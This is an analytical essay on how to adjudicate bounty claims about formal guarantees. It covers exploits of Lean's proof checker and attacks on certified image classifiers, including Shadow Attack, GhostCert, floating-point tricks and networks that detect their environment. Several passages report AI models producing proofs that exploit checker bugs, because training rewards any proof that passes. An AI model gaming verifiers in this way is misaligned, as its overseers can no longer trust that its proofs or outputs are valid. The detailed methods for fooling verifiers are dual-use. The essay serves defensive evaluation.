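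The objection is right about the theorem. In the title's defence, Lean's developers were hardly more careful in their own summary. Their June slides still state that an AI "proved the code correct", and a customer who read only that line would reasonably think that the code included the part that opens archives. The commenter akoboldfrying made the more useful criticism, that of the theorem. It is natural and attractive to prove that decompression reverses compression, but this leaves open what happens when someone decompresses data that never went through the compressor, which is exactly the kind of data attackers supply.

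Read as a verdict, the title would wrongly imply that the claim was refuted. Some commenters went too far in the other direction and treated the findings as unimportant. The commenter vatsachak replied that a buffer overflow in Lean itself was big news regardless of the title.

### Attacks on the proof checker

The lean-zip bugs did not involve the kernel. A kernel bug can be a soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a proof of a false statement. Any statement can then be proved, just as it can from contradictory premises.

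Wayne, in Computer Things, includes bugs in the checker only for completeness, because they are so much rarer than the other failures. Their rarity began to look doubtful in the summer of 2026, when the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) listed fixes for five soundness bugs and one possible one. Wayne may still be right that these bugs rarely cause failures by accident, since the most notorious of them took deliberate effort to exploit.

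Lean gives proof authors unusual freedom. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, code that runs while Lean is processing the file, and these can alter the notation in which a theorem is written or tamper with the memory of the process that checks it. Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (January 2026) presented a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that worked this way. Hanson forced a negative number into a slot meant for natural numbers. The kernel's fast arithmetic then computed that the number was both at most 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and larger than that, which is a contradiction.

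Hanson wasn't sure whether this counted as a soundness bug. Henrik Böving, who works on Lean's checking tools, replied that everyday Lean assumes a well-meaning user and takes shortcuts to be fast. Böving wrote that it has severe problems against a hostile user, and that these may be impossible to fix. The exploit got past two of the tools people used to recheck proofs, and Hanson thought someone could have used it to claim the rewards on the website TheoremMarketplace, which was paying in play money because its creator had doubted that it was secure.

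Hanson's attack did not work against comparator, a tool that Lean's developers built to check proofs from hostile authors. Whoever sets the problem writes a challenge file that contains the theorem without a proof. The author submits a solution, and comparator builds it in a sandbox that limits what the author's code can reach. It then writes out the finished proof as plain text and checks that text outside the sandbox. Hanson's impossible number became an ordinary positive number when comparator wrote it out, and the proof failed.

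### Two notices in one week

In July 2026, Lean's developers published two notices about kernel bugs. Both bugs let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept any theorem, but their consequences differed.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel can exploit it. Such metaprograms already had cruder ways to cheat, so the developers judged that the bug "does not create a new attack vector". The bug did not affect Comparator, their recommended tool for possibly dishonest proofs.

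Six days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) announced a bug that could be exploited even against comparator. Ramana Kumar had published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when even, or tripling it and adding one when odd, you will eventually reach 1. Gopinathan, of the lean-zip test, traced the disproof to the kernel three days later.

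When certain type definitions had an unused parameter, the kernel dropped that parameter before checking it, so an author could hide an invalid expression there. Unlike Hanson's malformed number, that expression is still there after comparator writes the proof out as text.

Nanoda, an independent second Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, did examine the parameter and should have caught the error. But the developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, excerpted by skybrian, explains that a week-old version of nanoda had a separate bug that would let it accept the hidden expression. Kumar, who had used AI to produce the proof, believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

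Lean's developers stress that the kernel bug was an error in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic. They fixed it within about an hour of the report. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, still treated it as a security vulnerability, scored it 7.1 out of 10, and published a proof of 0 = 1 that listed no axioms. Brossard also warned that no stable release contained the fix, which contradicts the date on Lean's notice. An adjudicator should therefore test the release instead of relying on either document.

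Brossard advised organisations to recheck their existing proofs on a repaired kernel. This is sensible and takes little effort, though few proofs written in good faith are likely to fail. An author can trigger the bug only by passing a definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal input route rejects the invalid expression.

Whether Kumar's proof refutes a claim about comparator depends on how the claim is worded. The tool's original documentation, leanprover's *Comparator* (2025), lists six assumptions and three conclusions, which makes it a good model for a bounty page. One assumption is that the Lean kernel is correct, so under that wording the claim stands and the gap Kumar found is in the assumption.

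*Validating a Lean Proof*, the current guidance in the Lean Language Reference, tells users to run several checkers and assumes instead that no single implementation bug affects all of them. Kumar exploited one bug in the kernel and another in nanoda, and neither bug affected both. If someone got a false proof past every checker by using a different bug for each, the proof would satisfy the assumption as written and so count as a counterexample to the guarantee. The developers presumably meant to exclude such a proof as well. But if they assumed that no false proof passes all the checkers, they would be guaranteeing little. A claimant running a bounty would do better to name the checkers and their versions and accept the risk that someone gets a false proof past them all.

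### The extra axiom in a false proof of Fermat

The security company Trail of Bits produced another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, this time without any bug in the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean had two versions of a function that cuts a piece out of a text. The kernel uses the logical definition, and the other version is faster compiled code. For a one-byte piece starting at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code gave back the whole original.

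Lean's native_decide command lets an author settle a question by running compiled code. Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to prove that the piece was empty and native_decide to prove that the same piece contained "a truly marvelous proof". Fermat's theorem follows from that contradiction, and the editor displayed the blue check marks that normally indicate a finished proof.

The list of axioms revealed the trick. Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on, and a normal proof uses at most three: propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. This proof had a fourth, flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1, which records that the proof assumes the result of a compiled computation is correct. Lean had therefore checked only that Fermat's theorem follows if the compiled code is right, and the compiled code was wrong.

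A guarantee that allows only the three standard axioms survives this attack, and anyone who follows it will notice the fourth, so the verdict is "claim stands, no gap". If a bounty's rules allow native_decide without listing the compiler as an assumption, the same file refutes the claim. Allowing native_decide safely is awkward because, since version 4.29, Lean has created a separate axiom for each native_decide computation, and a checker may have to accept any axiom whose name fits a pattern. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the manual for one such checker, warns that a dishonest author can give a malicious axiom a matching name.

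Reading the axiom list is not enough on its own, though. Hanson's proof listed only propext, and Brossard's listed nothing.

### Whether the author of a proof may be dishonest

Every one of these attacks needed an author who meant to deceive the checker. A guarantee about Lean proofs therefore has to state whether it covers such authors, and so does a bounty. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Timothy Chow points out that nobody can defend against every adversary. Chow contrasts a state that wants to pass off a weak cipher as secure with an AI model that has no ill intent but is good at finding subtle bugs, and asks people to say explicitly which they have in mind.

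The Lean Language Reference now distinguishes honest authors, who are trying to create a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to trick the reader or exploit bugs. For honest authors, the check marks and the axiom list are usually sufficient. Rechecking the stored proof with a tool called lean4checker adds protection against simple cheating. For anything that may be malicious, the developers recommend comparator, for example in proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes.

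They also class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, because training can reward any proof that passes, even if the model intends nothing. The discussion in Rute includes a case from April 2025, when Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs published with the model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid. These proofs relied on a bug that made Lean close an unfinished step without a warning. Nobody had set out to cheat, and checking the axiom list would have exposed the problem.

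In a bounty, a claimant may submit a proof that a product is safe, and a finder may submit a proof that it isn't. Both have money at stake, and the adjudicator should check both proofs in the same way. The table below shows how the choice of rule changes the verdicts for a prize offered to whoever proves a theorem. It assumes that the claimant vouches for the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms.

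| Attack | Claim covers honest authors, with the ordinary kernel as judge | Claim covers any author, with comparator as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's malformed number | Claim stands, gap found | Claim stands, no gap |
| Kernel bug fixed in 4.32.1 | Claim stands, gap found | Claim stands, no gap |
| Kernel bug fixed in 4.32.2 | Claim stands, gap found | Claim refuted |
| Trail of Bits' false proof | Claim stands, no gap | Claim stands, no gap |

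The narrower claim is never wrong, but the claimant can still lose the prize money to a false proof three times. The broader claim is riskier for the claimant's reputation, but it stops two of those three attacks, and the third clearly refutes it. The broader claim is the better choice for anyone who pays strangers for proofs.

Comparator's approval may still not justify paying at once. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, published in September 2026, the researchers Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof that passes comparator will fool experts within a year. To win, Max needs a flawed proof that at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss and that nobody exposes for 48 hours. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, expects more soundness bugs but thinks the tricks needed to exploit them are conspicuous and break easily when someone inspects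 the proof in a different way. Kumar's disproof partly supports Thomas, because people could quickly see that it was cheating. But it claimed to disprove a famous conjecture, which invited suspicion, and a false proof about obscure software would attract far fewer readers.

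## Inputs outside the set the guarantee covers

Someone who wants to fool a certified image classifier can usually do so by submitting a picture that the guarantee does not cover, which is easier than finding a fault in the proof or its checker. A slight change of lighting is enough to produce such a picture.

Suppose someone brightens all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour picture by 0.02, or about five brightness steps. The L2 length of this change is

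√150,528 × 0.02 ≈ 388 × 0.02 ≈ 7.8.

A viewer would barely notice the difference. But a certificate with a radius of 0.64, as in the earlier example of randomized smoothing, would not cover the brightened picture, because its distance from the original is about twelve times that radius.

The choice of norm matters as much as the radius. In the L-infinity norm, the same brightening has a length of only 0.02. A common L-infinity radius is 8/255, or about 0.031, and a certificate of that size would cover the brightened picture. It would not cover a picture in which one number had changed by 0.6, although the L2 certificate would. Cullen and colleagues prove a general rule for converting between norms, under which an L2 certificate of radius r for a picture of d numbers rules out L-infinity attacks only up to r/√d. Here that is 0.64/388, or 0.0016, which is less than half of one brightness step,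 so the certificate gives almost no protection against an attacker who can change every number a little.

A claimant can admit such a mismatch in advance. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a paper on software that detects network attacks, measures the attacker's budget in L-infinity and the certificate in L2. It warns readers not to treat the result as a full L-infinity certificate. If a finder then evades the software within the attacker's budget but outside the L2 radius, the verdict should be "claim stands, no gap". The attack is still a problem for users, but no one who had read the warning could have relied on the certificate to prevent it. Without the warning, the same attack would reveal a gap.

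### An early dispute over the norm

In 2017 Aleksander Madry's lab at MIT published a model that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures, and invited the public to attack it. The lab had trained the model on attacked pictures to make it resistant. The rules allowed attackers to change each pixel by at most 0.3. The lab had no proof that the defence worked, only evidence that strong attacks had failed, but the argument that followed applies equally to certificates.

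Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, deliberately ignored the limit. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a model can undo small changes by in effect rounding each pixel. Sharma and Chen used an attack that keeps the sum of all the changes (the L1 norm) small, so it alters a few pixels strongly. They built the images against three undefended models, tried them on Madry's, and fooled it 99.6% of the time with an average total change of 58. The standard L-infinity attack needed a per-pixel limit of 0.8 and a total change of 271 to fool it as often.

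They complained that the contest's rule "imposes an unrealistic constraint on the attacker", and argued that their pictures looked almost unaltered. The evidence for the second claim is thin, because they did not test it on viewers and the pictures they printed came from a milder setting of the attack, which fooled the model only 40% of the time.

Other researchers treated Madry's claim as intact. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested nine published defences that had no proofs, each under the limits its authors had set. Six failed completely and one partly, so those claims were refuted. Madry's training method was one of the two that held up, and the paper cites Sharma and Chen's result only as a sign that the method gives limited protection under other norms. Carlini and colleagues cite the same result as an example of useful research outside a defence's threat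 model, which their rule does not count as a break. Madry co-wrote that rule, so it could look self-serving, but his co-authors include researchers known for breaking defences.

The verdict is "claim stands, gap found", at least for the pictures in which people still see the original digit. Some pictures may not meet that condition. Sharma and Chen mention that the L-infinity attack, given a large enough limit, seemed to turn a "1" into a "3". If it did, the attack failed, because "3" is the right answer for the new picture.

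### The Shadow Attack

An attacker facing a certified classifier may need a wrong answer that also comes with a certificate. In the earlier airport example, a smuggler needs both if the software sends every picture without a certificate to a human inspector. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed the Shadow Attack to get both.

An ordinary attack looks for the change δ that most increases the model's error while keeping the length of δ below a limit. Ghiasi and colleagues replace the limit with three penalties, and maximise

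L(x + δ) − λc·C(δ) − λtv·TV(δ) − λs·Dissim(δ).

L measures the error, and the three λs are weights that the attacker chooses.

- C(δ) grows with the average change in each colour channel, so it discourages large overall shifts in brightness or colour.
- TV(δ), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, so it favours smooth changes over speckles.
- Dissim(δ) grows when the changes to red, green and blue differ, so it favours lightening or darkening a spot without tinting it.

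The result looks like a faint shadow across the picture. The formula doesn't directly limit the L2 length of the change, which can be very large because a soft shadow, like uniform brightening, slightly changes thousands of pixel values.

Randomized smoothing calculates the certified radius from the share of noisy copies that agree, so to get a certificate, the attack takes 400 noisy copies and pushes them all towards the same wrong class. In one example, the copies of a black swan picture agree on "hook", and the classifier certifies that label. On pictures for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the attack always caused a wrong answer, and it still succeeded 98.5% of the time when Ghiasi and colleagues restricted it to purely grey shadows.

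The experiments compared the average certified radius of natural and attacked images on CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in a thousand.

| Collection | Noise level σ | Mean radius, natural pictures | Mean radius, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
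| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked pictures had larger radii on average than the unattacked ones, so anyone who trusted pictures with larger radii more would have trusted the attacked ones more. On ImageNet, the average radii were about equal at the lowest noise level, and the attacked pictures had clearly smaller radii at the other two. Ghiasi and colleagues' claim that attacked pictures have larger radii on average therefore holds for only part of their table. However, the ImageNet figures may understate the attack's strength, because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes to save computing time.

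Deterministic certificates are also vulnerable. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that calculates, layer by layer, how far an L-infinity change can shift a network's output. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, its smaller models correctly classified and certified 28% of natural images, but misclassified and certified 33% of attacked images. For a radius of 2/255, the attack's success rate is roughly 15% according to the paper's text, but its table implies nearly half.

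The certificates for these wrong answers are true. Suppose the natural picture has a certificate for "swan" with radius r₁, and the attacked one has a certificate for "hook" with radius r₂. If the two balls overlapped, the classifier would have to give any picture in the overlap both answers, which is impossible. So the two pictures must be at least r₁ + r₂ apart, and the Shadow Attack changes the picture by more than that.

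This gives an adjudicator a quick test. If a finder submits two certified pictures that have different answers and are closer together than the sum of their certified radii, at least one of the certificates is false. That refutes a deterministic claim, but a claim based on randomized smoothing allows for a few such errors.

No Shadow Attack picture is known to fail this test, so the verdict is "claim stands, gap found". Despite their paper's title, Ghiasi and colleagues also write that their attack does not invalidate the certificates.

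### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack makes very large changes. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether an attacker could get a false certificate with smaller ones. Their attack, GhostCert, finds the pixels that most influence the classifier's decision and uses the Segment Anything Model to divide the picture along the outlines of objects. It scores each segment by how well it overlaps with the influential pixels, then changes only the five best. It works on many noisy copies at once and keeps the changes within a fixed L2 budget of between 2 and 10.

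In two examples from Vo and colleagues, the Shadow Attack needs changes of length 13.3 and 12.9, while GhostCert needs 4 and 6. Both GhostCert changes are smaller than the change from brightening every pixel by 0.02. The original pictures had certified radii of 0.40 and 0.58, and the altered ones have 1.23. That is the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.5 with the 1,000 noisy copies that Vo and colleagues used, so the classifier presumably assigned every copy to the wrong class.

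They tested three defences on ImageNet, using 100 correctly certified pictures for each model and noise level. Against a group of three networks voting together at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded almost every time and the Shadow Attack about 40% of the time. When the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded over 80% of the time and the Shadow Attack just over 20%. Both attacks did much worse on this task at higher noise levels. The third defence, DensePure, uses an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded against it between 30% and 100% of the time, depending on the budget, with spoofed radii similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller.

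The near-perfect rate counts abstentions as successes, because the paper's appendix says an attack without a chosen class succeeds whenever the classifier does not certify the original answer. The 80% figure is better evidence of false certificates, since those attacks had to get a certificate for a chosen class. In one test of attacks with a chosen class, changes of length 2 made a single network abstain on 84% of pictures. A smuggler could use abstentions to overwhelm the human inspectors, but a certificate does not promise that the classifier will always answer.

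Vo and colleagues also ran a user study. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of altered pictures, one from GhostCert and one from the Shadow Attack, and asked which looked more natural. Between 58% and 74% chose GhostCert's, with the clearest preference at the smallest budget. But the workers never compared an altered picture with the original, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would notice the changes.

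The important question for an adjudicator is whether people still see the original object. If they do, as the printed examples suggest, the verdict is again "claim stands, gap found". Vo and colleagues also state that their attack leaves the certificates valid.

### How the wording can change the verdict

These verdicts assume a modestly worded claim. For example, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines a certificate as a guarantee that the prediction is constant within the specified perturbation set.

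Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that sounds much stronger. It applies to a model that checks each picture as it arrives and answers only if it can certify the answer, and it guarantees that if the model answers, the picture is not an adversarial example. The proof assumes that the attacker changed the original picture by at most ε. The original then lies inside the ball around the submitted picture, and the certificate shows that both get the same answer.

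Suppose a company advertises that "certified pictures are never adversarial" and mentions no limit on the attacker. A single Shadow Attack picture is a counterexample, so the claim should be judged refuted, even though the theorem it was copied from is correct.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A published certificate can also help an attacker find a smaller change that produces a wrong answer. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts at the original picture and takes a step slightly longer than the certified radius, since every shorter step is certain to fail. It repeats this from each new point until the answer changes. The wrong answer usually has a certificate of its own, which the attack then uses to move back towards the original picture. As long as each step stays inside the new certificate's ball, the answer stays wrong and the total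 change shrinks.

On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the new attack's median successful change had length 1.14, compared with 2.05 for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. The new attack took about 4.5 seconds per picture, and PGD took 51. The medians are not fully comparable, because each covers only that attack's successes, and the new attack succeeded on 63% of pictures while PGD succeeded on 82%. On CIFAR-10, where both attacks succeeded about equally often, the medians were closer, at 0.83 for the new attack and 0.92 for PGD.

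Cullen and colleagues stress that they do not compromise any individual certificate. All their pictures lie outside the certified balls, so, as with GhostCert, the verdict on each picture is "claim stands, gap found" if people still see the original object.

Cullen and colleagues propose keeping certificates, and the vote shares behind them, confidential. This would be awkward for a bounty, since nobody can refute a certificate without seeing it. It also fits badly with Carlini and colleagues' rule that an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract its secrets. Anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the certificate, and the attack still worked better than its rivals with only an estimate of σ. A claimant running a bounty should publish the certificates and assume that attackers will use them.

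### Whether certificates amount to security

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues conclude from attacks like these that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their Theorem 1 is that a certificate does not show whether anyone has tampered with the picture, since wrong answers can have certificates too. In their view, a user can reliably learn from the method only that a certificate is missing.

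This claim and the theorem of Mangal and colleagues, by which a certified picture is not adversarial, are both correct because they make different assumptions about the attacker. If the attacker can change a picture by at most ε, a certificate of that radius guarantees that the change did not affect the answer, but if the attacker can make any change, the certificate rules out nothing. The disagreement is about how often attackers in practice stay within ε, which no theorem can settle.

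Theorem 1 is also consistent with using certificates as a rough warning. In the ImageNet results for the Shadow Attack, attacked pictures had an average radius of 0.64 and natural ones 1.04, so an unusually small radius was a reason for suspicion. Cullen and colleagues accept such comparisons as a rule of thumb that lacks theoretical backing. The rule can fail, since the two pictures printed in GhostCert have larger radii than their originals.

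Mangal and colleagues made the case for certificates two years earlier. Like Carlini and colleagues, they defend Lp robustness as a minimal requirement, in their case for using a model where security is critical. They also argue that the same mathematics extends to other kinds of change. For instance, a rotation has one parameter, its angle, so a certificate can cover a range of angles. Uniform brightening also has one parameter, so a claimant could certify every brightening of up to 0.02 without covering all the other changes of length 7.8.

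Their third argument is that a certificate also rules out attacks that nobody has invented yet. This matters because each of the seven defences that *Obfuscated Gradients* wholly or partly broke had withstood its own authors' attacks.

Cullen and colleagues concede that any improvement helps, but still expect certificates to create false confidence. They compare certificates to privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising. Their prediction is plausible but untested. They present no case of this happening with certified classifiers, and there may be few to find, because Mangal and colleagues note that certified defences are not widely used.

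Mangal and colleagues have the better argument about whether to build certified models, while Cullen and colleagues have the better one about how to describe them to a buyer. Theorem 1 explains why so many attacks on certificates get the verdict "claim stands, gap found", but it doesn't refute any certificate that promises only an unchanged answer.

### Why a larger ball is no cure

Enlarging the ball to cover more attacks can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. Sharma and Chen retrained Madry's model with higher perturbation limits. The model classified 98% of unaltered digits correctly when trained at 0.3 but only 11% at 0.4, about the same as if it had given every digit the same label.

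Better training methods have since reached 0.4. But some changes inside a large ball alter what the picture shows, and the guarantee then requires the model to give the wrong answer, however well it is trained.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this on a certified MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues, who had proved that for 87% of the test digits, the model gives the original digit's label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. For each of 100 digits, Tramèr and colleagues found the nearest picture of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it as far as the limit permitted. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

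Viewers agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits. At least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 88% of the digits altered by hand and 37% of those altered automatically. The model kept the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits, as its makers had proved it would, so its labels matched the viewers' on only 63% of them. On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched 12% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

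Tramèr and colleagues call this a break of a certified defence, although they write that the proof is "mathematically correct". Whether the claim failed depends on what "87% accuracy" means. Researchers usually define accuracy under attack by the label of the original picture, and under that definition the claim stands and Tramèr and colleagues found a gap in what it covers. But a claim in a brochure that 87% of answers will be right under any such attack would be false, because the model got 12% of the handmade digits right, and those digits stay within the limit and were made from randomly chosen test digits.

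Choosing a better radius doesn't solve the problem. For a given picture, let ε* be the length of the shortest change that turns it into a picture of something else. If the certified radius is smaller than ε*, an attacker may find a change longer than the radius that leaves the object intact and still fools the model. If the radius is larger than ε*, the certified ball contains a picture of something else, and the model has to give it the original picture's label. A single radius could avoid both errors only if every change that leaves the object intact were shorter than every change that turns it into something else.

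Enlarging an L2 ball to cover harmless changes can also bring in changes to the object itself. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an L2 length of 19. Brightening a 224 by 224 picture by 0.05 has about the same length. A guarantee over a ball large enough to cover that brightening could therefore require a model to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

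A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as recognising the objects in the pictures. Tramèr and colleagues prove this by showing what a perfect measure would make possible. If pictures of the same thing were always closer together than pictures of different things, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

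Their results also weaken the argument that Lp robustness is a minimum requirement. That argument holds only if every change inside the ball leaves the right answer unchanged. Mangal and colleagues state this assumption explicitly when they prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. They consider it realistic because images of different classes are far apart in standard datasets. But the assumption is false on MNIST at 0.4. The altered digits were not in the dataset, so the distances between its images are weak evidence about them.

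Smaller balls reduce the problem but don't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues also tested Madry's method on automatically altered digits within its own limit of 0.3. When people gave an altered digit a new label, the model's answer never matched it, while an undefended model's answer matched a third of the time. Even models trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones on larger changes. In their results table, the researchers put an asterisk beside every figure for which the altered pictures exceeded a defence's stated limit, and told readers not to count those as attacks. An adjudicator could well ask finders to mark their results in the same way.

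The table below shows how three wordings of a guarantee affect the verdict on a Shadow Attack picture and on a digit that people relabel, assuming that viewers still see the original object in the Shadow Attack picture.

| Wording of the guarantee | Shadow Attack picture | Relabelled digit inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| No change up to the radius alters a certified answer | Claim stands, gap found | Claim stands, gap found |
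| No change up to the radius makes a correct certified answer wrong | Claim stands, gap found | Claim refuted |
| A certified answer is always correct | Claim refuted | Claim refuted, if the altered digit gets its own certificate |

The second wording is probably the one most buyers have in mind. Anyone who wants to use it should first test the radius on people, as Tramèr and colleagues did, by having someone alter pictures by hand up to the limit and asking others what they see. Not everyone has done this. Tramèr and colleagues mention two CIFAR-10 defences that aimed to resist L-infinity changes of 32/255, although other researchers had already shown that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human viewers.

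## When the deployed system differs from the one that was proved

A finder can also stay within the covered inputs and look for a difference between the system in the proof and the system in use. With neural networks, that difference is often in the arithmetic, because the proofs usually treat every number as exact, while computers round numbers.

### Why the order of addition changes a sum

A computer stores a 64-bit floating-point number with 53 significant binary digits. Let a be 2⁵³, about 9 quadrillion. Just above a, there is room only for even numbers, so a + 1 rounds back to a. The sum of the same three numbers then depends on the order in which the computer adds them:

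(a + 1) − a = 0

(a − a) + 1 = 1

Precision has a similar effect. If a is 2²⁴, the first line gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps fewer digits.

A neural network mostly computes long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a sum into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many pictures they process at once. The order can also vary from run to run. Because the order affects rounding, the same network can give slightly different scores on two machines. This rarely changes its answer, because the winning class usually leads by far more than the rounding error, but an attacker can search for pictures on which the lead is small enough for rounding to change the answer.

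Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist L-infinity attacks and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that should either prove that no change within the ball alters the answer or find one that does. They darkened each picture until MIPVerify only just certified it, and darkening it by another ten-millionth would have lost the certificate. They used MIPVerify to find the picture in the ball on which the winning class had the smallest lead, then made tiny random changes to that picture, without leaving the ball, until the network's answer changed.

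Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 pictures from each collection, using five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a software library. The attack worked in 82 of 320 cases, and at least once against each of the five. A fast GPU algorithm that rounds more heavily than the others was the most vulnerable, accounting for 32 of the 82 successes.

Each success shows that a certificate was false for the program that ran. If the claim covers that program and doesn't list exact arithmetic as an assumption, the verdict is "claim refuted". If the claim does list that assumption, the verdict is "claim stands, gap found". The practical danger seems modest, though, because the attacker has to prepare the original picture as well as the altered one. The largest lead that the attack overturned was 0.00032, and some of the leads it failed to overturn were thousands of times larger.

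Jia and Rinard reject adding a safety margin, such as proving robustness up to 0.1 and promising it only up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is wide enough. A looser verifier, CROWN, resisted their first attack. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the darkened ones. But when they were free to design the network themselves, they fooled CROWN under all five ways of running it.

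### Networks that detect where they are running

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave normally in some environments and fail almost completely in others. They call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it certifies is true of the network computed with exact real numbers. It is practically sound if everything it certifies is true of the outputs the deployed network produces, under any rounding and order of addition that can occur there.

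They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for a plain sum. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the calculation, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. The exact result always lies between the two. Consider this sum, with 512 ones:

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³

Every step is exact when the sum is computed from left to right, so the verifier's lower and upper bounds are both 512. But if a machine starts with 2⁵³ and subtracts it at the end, rounding discards each 1 as it is added. The result is 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds even though they are mathematically correct.

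Szász and colleagues used such sums as switches. They gave an ordinary MNIST classifier an extra neuron that computes the sum. One result leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, and another makes them wrong. The classifier was 98.11% accurate with the switch off and 0.11% accurate with it on. To test the switches that respond to the order of addition, they used eight environments, combining two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten pictures. They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the networks, using 100 test digits.

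| Network | What switches on the bad behaviour | Environments in which it misbehaved | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | A different precision from the verifier's | Every one with that precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Many departures from left-to-right addition | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | The large number comes in the first half of the sum | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
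| Order3 | The large number comes first or second | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Order1 also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so theoretically sound verifiers should catch it, and all of them did. Such behaviour can still be hard to notice in use. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network got nearly every digit wrong when the digits came one at a time but worked normally when they came in batches of ten.

Order3 is weaker evidence than its row suggests, since none of the tested environments triggered it. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, because nobody can list every order of addition a complex system might use. That is reasonable advice for verifier designers, but an adjudicator who accepts only reproducible breaks would want to see an environment in which the network fails. The Precision network and Order2 meet that requirement.

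They offer no practically sound verifier, and suspect that finding the order of addition that gives the most extreme result is computationally intractable. The problem is much easier if the machine always adds in the same known order. Interval arithmetic that follows this order and uses the machine's precision and rounding rules bounds the real output. A claimant can therefore prove a guarantee for one fixed environment and publish the details of that environment. Jia and Rinard likewise advise developers to state what their verifiers require of the software that runs the network. Both papers also mention networks that use integer or fixed-point arithmetic, which avoid much of the difficulty.

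### Whether a malicious network is a fair test

Someone who trains a classifier in good faith is very unlikely to end up with a neuron that adds and then subtracts 2⁵³. Such networks could still matter, because people may also use verifiers to vet networks they did not train. Jia and Rinard give the example of a system that accepts an untrusted network if the verifier finds it robust, which gives a dishonest supplier a reason to hide bad behaviour from the verifier. Searching the weights for suspicious numbers may not expose the manipulation, because the supplier can spread an extreme factor over several layers that each look harmless.

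Whether the test is fair depends on what the claimant sells, much as a guarantee about Lean proofs depends on whether it covers dishonest authors. A company that guarantees one of its own classifiers has promised nothing about a network that a finder built, so the verdict on Order2 would be "claim stands, no gap". But a company that sells the verifier for vetting other people's networks should expect such attacks, because its customers want to rule them out.

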